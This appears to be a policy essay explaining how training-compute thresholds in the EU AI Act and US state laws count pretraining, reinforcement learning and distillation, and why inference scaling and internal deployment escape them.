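# Why training-compute reporting thresholds miss internal deployment and inference scaling

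## Training-compute thresholds and the duties they trigger

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law on artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that uses more than that number to train a model takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing an account of the model's risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with a threshold of 10^26.

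Training compute describes how a developer made a model, so a regulator who knows it still doesn't know how capable the model is, who is running it, or for what purpose. Critics of the thresholds think this gap has grown, because developers now get much of a model's capability from later stages of training and from computation used while the model runs, and because they use strong models inside their own companies. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what the laws count toward the threshold and partly on what they require once a model crosses it.

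### What a threshold counts

Training-compute thresholds are set in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers, usually an addition or a multiplication, and a threshold refers to the total number of operations. This total is easy to confuse with the speeds that chip makers quote, which are in FLOP per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly spells out the unit in the state laws as operations "per second". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

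Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it executes about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 1,000 such chips a year, and 10^26 would take 10,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time because they never sustain the rated speed.

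Developers spend these operations in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on examples chosen for some purpose and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Training compute is the total FLOP spent producing the model, though the laws differ on which stages count. Running the finished model is called inference, and the FLOP this takes are inference compute. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks with many steps. Agents use a lot of inference compute because the model runs again at every step.

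For pretraining, engineers have a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. The training software then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more operations. That makes about 6N operations for each of the D tokens. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used.

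Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well over the European threshold and about a third of California's. To reach California's 10^26 operations by pretraining alone, the developer would have to train the same model on nearly 42 trillion tokens.

The formula also leaves out the compute used to run the model. N and D stop changing once training ends, so C does too, and no amount of use brings the model closer to a legal threshold. Running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 8×10^11 FLOP here, so total inference compute passes training compute after some 45 trillion tokens. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that total inference compute for a system deployed at scale can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of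 ten).

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued for the measure in 2024, when the first thresholds were new. Their main argument was that training compute tracks capability. Researchers had found that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be better at both useful and harmful tasks.

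Training compute is only a loose guide to a model's specific abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of models that OpenAI built while developing GPT-3. They scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, and then did much better than chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Whether or not they are right, nobody could infer a model's abilities from its FLOP count. In 2023 or 2024, a legislator could reasonably expect only that the models with the highest counts would include the most capable ones.

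Another attraction of compute was that a developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model, and a count of users needs a released one. The EU Act relies on this difference in timing. Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that training takes "considerable planning", including the allocation of compute in advance, so a provider may know that a model will cross the threshold before it does.

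Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows roughly how much computation it has sold, and Heim and Koessler note that it could confirm a developer's total without exposing the developer's technical secrets. They also thought the measure hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. This assumes that compute outside the count cannot make up the difference, and much of the later criticism targets that assumption.

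Finally, large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. California's legislature included the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in its findings for *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025). It also concedes there that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then have to legislate again.

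Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They wanted thresholds to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study, and thought the results of that study should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They preferred to count only pretraining compute, whereas the EU and the three states also count later stages.

Heim and Koessler expected the threshold to need revision. At the time, the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so raising a threshold tenfold would offset only about 20 months of growth. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions. Under the statute, the department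 is to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are nearly the same as Heim and Koessler's reasons for choosing compute, so a department that follows them will find it hard to recommend another measure.

### The enacted rules

The table covers the federal order that introduced the training-compute threshold to American policy and the four laws that now contain one. Its entries for the state laws are based on the California statute already cited, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

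| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations in training; a separate line for computing clusters, set in operations per second | Notify the government of current or planned training; report on security; share safety-test results; report large clusters | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate other models | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | In application since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
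| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on large developers | All developers above the line: a transparency report at release, and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with 72 hours for incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | Signed 19 December 2025; rewritten March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
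| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in New York, with a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit for large developers | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit due from 2028 |

Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the government how they protected the models' weights (the trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. As Heim and Koessler point out, the order's separate threshold for computing clusters applied to the mere possession of hardware, which an owner can use either to train models or to run them. No other rule in the table is triggered by a developer's capacity for inference.

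President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and Congress has not enacted a threshold in its place. The administration returned to the subject after Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 of Mythos, which caught officials' attention because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

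In the EU, training compute is evidence for a legal test that is formally about capability. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and can designate a model that the provider should have notified but did not. After six months, the provider may request a reassessment if it has new reasons.

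The EU also has a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which Commission guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose and so has lighter duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a model above this threshold can fall outside the category and one below it can fall inside, depending on how general the model is.

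The threshold stayed at 10^25 after one attempt to raise it. When the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal left an "outdated" threshold in place (Euronews, 2025). The Parliament and the Council adopted the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists no later amendment. Since 2 August, however, the Commission has had new enforcement powers. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

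The American state laws treat the number as a definition, which leaves less room for judgment. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model" even if its developer can show that it is harmless, and officials cannot bring a smaller model under the law by designating it. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute, even before the total passes 10^26.

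In California, a frontier developer's duties also depend on its revenue. A developer with revenue below $500 million must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, giving contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. The report need not cover what the model can do or what harm it might cause. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage, through means such as weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

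New York adopted the same structure in two steps. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 used compute to decide which developers counted as large. An amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Another bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add outside verification; it went to committee in July. New York's penalties are small compared with Europe's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

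Illinois goes further than California and New York on verification by requiring an annual independent audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates many of the substantive duties to 2028, and under the statute the audit is one of them. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer and must see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit covers only compliance with duties on frontier models, so it excludes models trained with less than 10^26 operations. As of October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with enacted laws of this type.

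### Which models, and what about their use

Arguments over these laws tend to conflate which models trigger a duty with what that duty requires developers to disclose about how they use those models.

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue has trained only the model worked out above, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and uses 50,000 agents built on it for its own research. SB 53 does not apply. Doubling the number of agents would not change that, because the law does not count inference compute. If the company instead spent another 6.5×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold, because California counts that stage. The threshold misses this company's agents, and stricter reporting duties would not help, since they would bind only developers already above it.

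Suppose a second company of the same size trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP and never releases it. This model exceeds the compute threshold, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only on deployment, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so the company never owes one. Whether regulators learn about the model then depends on other duties, and California has some that cover a large developer's internal use. Whether European rules cover such a model is less settled, though Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

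California could cover the first company by lowering its threshold to 10^25 operations, but that would not change the reports the second company owes, so the second case needs a different fix.

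## Post-training, reinforcement learning and how the law counts them

The four current laws with compute thresholds all count post-training, so the common complaint that they leave it out is wrong. The complaint was fairer in 2024. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found it unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning at all. It is still fair to object that thresholds count every FLOP equally, even though a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

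### How reinforcement learning adds capability

A pretrained model continues text. Given a maths problem, it may write a solution or more problems, since its training text contains both. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers first, so it responds in the right form. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

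*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of working and 2,048 of solution per attempt. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely, and the adjusted model starts on a new batch. The paper's longest run repeated this about 7,400 times.

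The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt then earns the average reward. Khatri and colleagues filter out such problems. RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, so it builds on pretraining and can't replace it.

RL can teach a model to reason without anyone showing it how. Attempts in which the model works in steps, checks a result or drops a bad approach succeed more often, so RL reinforces those habits and produces a reasoning model. To train an agent, the developer rewards a sequence of actions instead of a written solution. For example, the model opens files, edits code and runs it, and gets the reward if the tests pass at the end. RL also teaches the model to make good use of longer reasoning, so part of the benefit appears only when users devote more inference compute to each task.

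The compute for all this goes into writing attempts, scoring them and updating the model. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it about 6N. If the developer uses every attempt once, writing takes a quarter of the FLOP. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, writing takes 20N for every 6N of learning, or more than three-quarters of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives an extreme case from outside language models. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to learn from it.

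Scoring can take almost no compute or quite a lot. Checking a final answer takes little, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that some developers use a second model to judge the steps in between, which requires additional inference compute.

In reinforcement learning (RL), generating the model's attempts usually takes most of the chip time, even when it doesn't use most of the FLOP, because chips run well below their rated speed when they produce text token by token. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of the rated speed and pretraining 15–35%. A developer that converts its RL chip-hours to FLOP at the pretraining rate could therefore overstate its RL compute about twofold.

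### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare post-training with pretraining, researchers ask how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model pretrained with C FLOP performs as well on some test, after post-training, as a model pretrained with 5C FLOP without it. The post-training then has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In general the gain is the number g for which

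performance(g × C, without post-training) = performance(C, with post-training)

Davidson and colleagues made the best-known early estimates of the gain from post-training in 2023. Heim and Koessler, citing them and a second study, wrote that post-training can be worth up to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually used about 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from a small robotics model. With a fivefold gain and fine-tuning at 1%, a model pretrained with 2×10^25 FLOP could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26, while the compute counted under the law would rise only to 2.02×10^25.

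How much fine-tuning improves a model depends heavily on the test. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But Erben and colleagues add that such small models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones when reasoning across subjects. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that fine-tuning mostly adjusts general abilities a model already has. They found that it raised general performance by only about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute, and proposed counting fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15%. Their evidence on fine-tuning comes largely from models that predate large-scale RL on checkable tasks.

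If post-training gives every developer a tenfold gain, the models with the most training compute are still the strongest and the threshold still picks them out, although a given amount of training compute now corresponds to more capability. The threshold fails when gains differ so much between developers that a heavily post-trained model below it outperforms a lightly post-trained one above it.

### What more RL buys

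Pretraining has well-tested scaling laws. For RL the evidence is newer and less tidy. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share solved after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at nine times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

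The ceiling depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues did the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Two developers could therefore train the same model with the same number of RL FLOPs and get models with clearly different abilities.

The base model matters as well. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law in which learning efficiency depends on model size, based on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on maths problems. Returns also depend on how well the base model matches the problem set, according to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026). Zheng, Lyle and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) that RL still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. They found laws in two video games that held over a hundredfold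 increase in compute, but they doubt that every task has one. Their largest run used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold.

The most pessimistic estimate for frontier models comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), which uses charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute per task raised it from 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference, and roughly a million-fold to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining between GPT generations. One reason is that a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL it may get a single score for thousands of tokens.

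Ord argues that RL looked so productive because it started with almost no compute. A developer that raises RL compute tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord's figures can be turned into a rough exchange rate. If a millionfold increase in RL is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the compute-equivalent gain grows with the cube root of RL compute:

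gain = (increase in RL)^(1/3)

A 1% increase in RL compute then adds about a third as much capability as a 1% increase in pretraining compute. But when RL is 1% of pretraining, that increase takes a hundredth as much compute, so an extra FLOP of RL adds about 33 times as much capability as an extra FLOP of pretraining. An extra FLOP of either adds the same amount when RL reaches a third of pretraining. When RL and pretraining are the same size, an extra FLOP of RL adds a third as much.

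The objection to counting all FLOP alike holds for a developer that is just starting to scale RL but, on these numbers, not for one that has already scaled it a long way. The average return on RL compute so far is much higher than the marginal return, though. Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. By the same exchange rate, that doubling was worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining. FLOP counts are therefore a poor way to compare a current reasoning model with a model from 2023, but a much better way to compare two models that have both had heavy RL.

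All of these numbers are uncertain. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts, some without numbers on the axis, and that better algorithms can steepen the curve. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one recipe had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope in the calculation above would move the break-even point from a third of pretraining compute to two-thirds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) casts doubt on any fixed break-even point, because the best share for RL rises with the total budget in its fitted model. That result is an extrapolation over budgets of 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, at least 10,000 times below the European threshold.

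### How much of training is now RL

Heim and Koessler counted only pretraining compute because scaling laws described pretraining, and because developers repeat fine-tuning so often that its compute is inconvenient to measure. They also considered fine-tuning compute too small to matter, a reason that has since become much weaker.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-R1, the released model, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for post-training as a whole. Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Ord reads xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 as showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026),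 by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. That report is second-hand, and most large developers publish no breakdown of their training compute.

Capability can also improve a lot without new pretraining. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. Under a law that counted only pretraining compute, all of those models would have had the same total.

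### What each law counts

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the training-compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The EU's rule is broader and more detailed. A recital to the AI Act mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

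| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and RL | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Counts | No express rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No express rule |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts | Need not count | No express rule |
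| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count | No express rule |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | No express rule |

The rule on discarded data matters most for RL. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers generating the attempts as well as training on them, but the statute is not explicit. A company that counted only the training updates would report a quarter less RL compute if it trained on every attempt, and more than three-quarters less if it trained on one in ten.

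Excluding research leaves out a large amount of compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The exclusion is still sensible because an experiment that teaches the staff something may improve every later model, and no formula could divide its compute among them.

The Commission allows providers' compute estimates to be off by 30% in either direction. A European provider could therefore report 8×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin is larger than all the RL compute in a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though not in one like Grok 4. Erben and colleagues had recommended that providers estimate their compute from both hardware use and model size and report both results, but the Commission lets them choose one method.

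### When the duty begins

Developers can easily add reinforcement learning in stages, so it is harder to tell when a model crosses a compute threshold than it was when one long pretraining run determined whether it did.

Suppose a Californian company pretrains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and adds 2×10^25 of RL. At 8×10^25 the model is below the state's threshold, and staff begin to use it. Some months later the company decides on another 3×10^25 of RL:

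6×10^25 + 2×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 1.1×10^26 FLOP

If the company had planned all three stages, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining, because SB 53 counts the compute a developer intends to use. If it decided on the last stage only later, it most plausibly becomes a frontier developer when it starts that stage. In the months before then, its staff were using a model the law didn't apply to, and an outsider could not have distinguished this company from one that had planned all three stages.

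The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this model passes that threshold two-thirds of the way through the final stage. On a literal reading, the company is a frontier developer for a while before it has a frontier model, and most of the duties concern frontier models.

Smaller instalments make intent harder to establish. A company that added 5×10^24 FLOP of RL each month to the model at 8×10^25 would reach exactly 10^26 after four months and exceed it in the fifth. In each of the first four months, it could truthfully say that the current round would not exceed the threshold. Whether this gets around the definition depends on whether an enforcer looks at the single round or at the company's plan for the year.

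The European rules handle this better. Suppose the company sells the model in Europe and every number in the example is a tenth as large, so the last stage takes the model from 8×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining and keep tracking it throughout the model's life. The two-week period for notifying the Commission would therefore normally start when the company decides to run the last stage, before any of the new RL takes place.

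A provider also cannot reset the count by giving each round of RL a new product name, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-4o, then o1, o3 and GPT-5 would count as one model under this approach. The approach is less clear when a provider trains two separate versions from one base. A literal reading would add up the RL compute from both, although neither version has benefited from the other's.

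A regulator learns little from such early notice, so Erben and colleagues recommend one notification when the provider allocates the compute, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final.

### Distillation and other companies' models

In the cases so far, one developer has done all the training. Training compute is much harder to count when a model's capability comes from another developer's model or from an earlier model.

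In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters, trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 2×10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those solutions, which takes another 3×10^24 FLOP. If the solutions stay private, the student's European total includes the compute used to generate them but not the compute used to train the teacher. The total is therefore 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold.

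Pistillo and Villalobos consider this a loophole. They estimate that reusing a model can save up to about ten times the training compute, and recommend that regulators take the saving into account. Multiplying this student's compute by ten would give 5×10^25, well over the European threshold. But the same multiplier would also put many weak students over the threshold. Counting the teacher's full training compute would be worse, since every small model with a large teacher would exceed the threshold. Epoch AI observes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in other uses, so benchmark scores may also overstate what the student has inherited.

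Oddly, the Commission's exclusion means that a developer must count the compute used to train another model if it starts from that model's weights, but not if it copies the same abilities by training on the model's outputs. If the teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how large it is, and so can only guess at the compute used to generate the solutions.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP and adds 2×10^25 FLOP of its own RL, it stays below the cutoff of 3×10^25 and does not become the provider, even though its RL alone is twice the threshold for systemic risk. If the start-up did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the cutoff would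 instead be a third of 10^25, about 3.3×10^24, and the start-up would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

The one-third figure is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge are less comfortable with the figure because they have seen fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute materially change what a model can do. This is what one would expect if post-training compute has diminishing returns.

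California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model already within its scope. SB 53 has only its general definitions, and they conflict in the start-up's case. A model's total compute includes the original training run and any compute the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which need not be the developer's own. The start-up's model therefore totals 1.1×10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the frontier-model threshold. The start-up has used 2×10^25 FLOP and the original developer used 9×10^25, so on that reading the model has no frontier developer. California could argue that the start-up "used" the original compute by building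 on it, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

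## How inference compute raises capability without more training

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so a law can at least add its compute to the training total. A user can also have the finished model do more work on each task without changing its parameters, and none of the four laws counts that work. The 400-billion-parameter model in the first section uses 8×10^11 FLOP per token, so an agent run of 50 million tokens uses at most 4×10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the model's training compute. Counting that run would barely change the total, yet the run may solve a problem that the model could never solve in a short answer.

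### Ways to spend more compute on one task

The simplest way to raise capability with inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. Each token depends on the text before it, including text the model has already written, so later tokens can build on intermediate results.

A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

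1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 50 attempts will include a success about 92% of the time. The user still has to find a correct answer among dozens of failures. Software tests or a proof checker can do this reliably. A vote among the answers, or a second model acting as judge, is less reliable. Repetition doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

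Search uses compute more selectively. The software has the model propose several next steps, scores the partial solutions and extends the promising ones. This avoids finishing attempts that went wrong early, but it requires a way to judge unfinished work.

Agents can also gather information during the task, perhaps working for hours or days. Long runs accumulate more text than a model can read at once, so the software replaces older text with a summary, called compaction.

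Whether one long run or several short ones use a token budget better depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, splitting a fixed token budget among ten attempts raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it raised the share only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Splitting began to outperform a single run at about 219,000 tokens on the first test and 9 million on the second, because each attempt at a hard maths problem needs many tokens to make progress. These scores count a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts is right, so matching them in practice would require someone to pick out the right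 one.

### Which tasks gain most

Extra inference compute helps most when the model gets feedback on whether it is making progress. For example, a coding agent can run a program's tests and try another approach if they fail. Without feedback, a model may keep refining a wrong answer or abandon a correct one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the gains depend on the task and on the method of search or checking.

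McFadyen and colleagues told models in half the runs whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. The feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath, possibly because the models had tools to check their own work on that benchmark.

Tasks that take people a long time also gain more from extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the time skilled humans need for 289 programming and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve them. The number of tokens rises as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields, but it explains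 why a fixed token limit reduces success most on long tasks, where an agent may run out of tokens while it still has approaches to try.

Results on medical questions were very different. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on HealthBench, which is scored using doctors' criteria, and all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge or whether the test setup and grading hid further gains.

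### Ord's rule of thumb

If inference can substitute for training, the question for a threshold is at what rate. Toby Ord proposed a rough answer in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The first term is the exponent of the pretraining compute, so 24 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The second is the increase in inference compute per task over the model's ordinary use. Ord's example gives this model 10,000 times more inference, which is four orders of magnitude:

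24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

By this estimate, the model performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (about 6.3×10^26), which Ord rounds to 10^27. The compute that counts toward the legal thresholds is still 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's.

The result depends heavily on the coefficient. Ord reports that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves capability as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pretraining compute, citing *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) and *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). Both papers predate reasoning models. The table applies that range to the same 10^24 model.

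| Coefficient | Equivalent training compute with 10,000 times more inference | Extra inference needed to match a 10^25 model | Extra inference needed to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^26 FLOP | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 6.3×10^26 FLOP | 27 times | 720 times |
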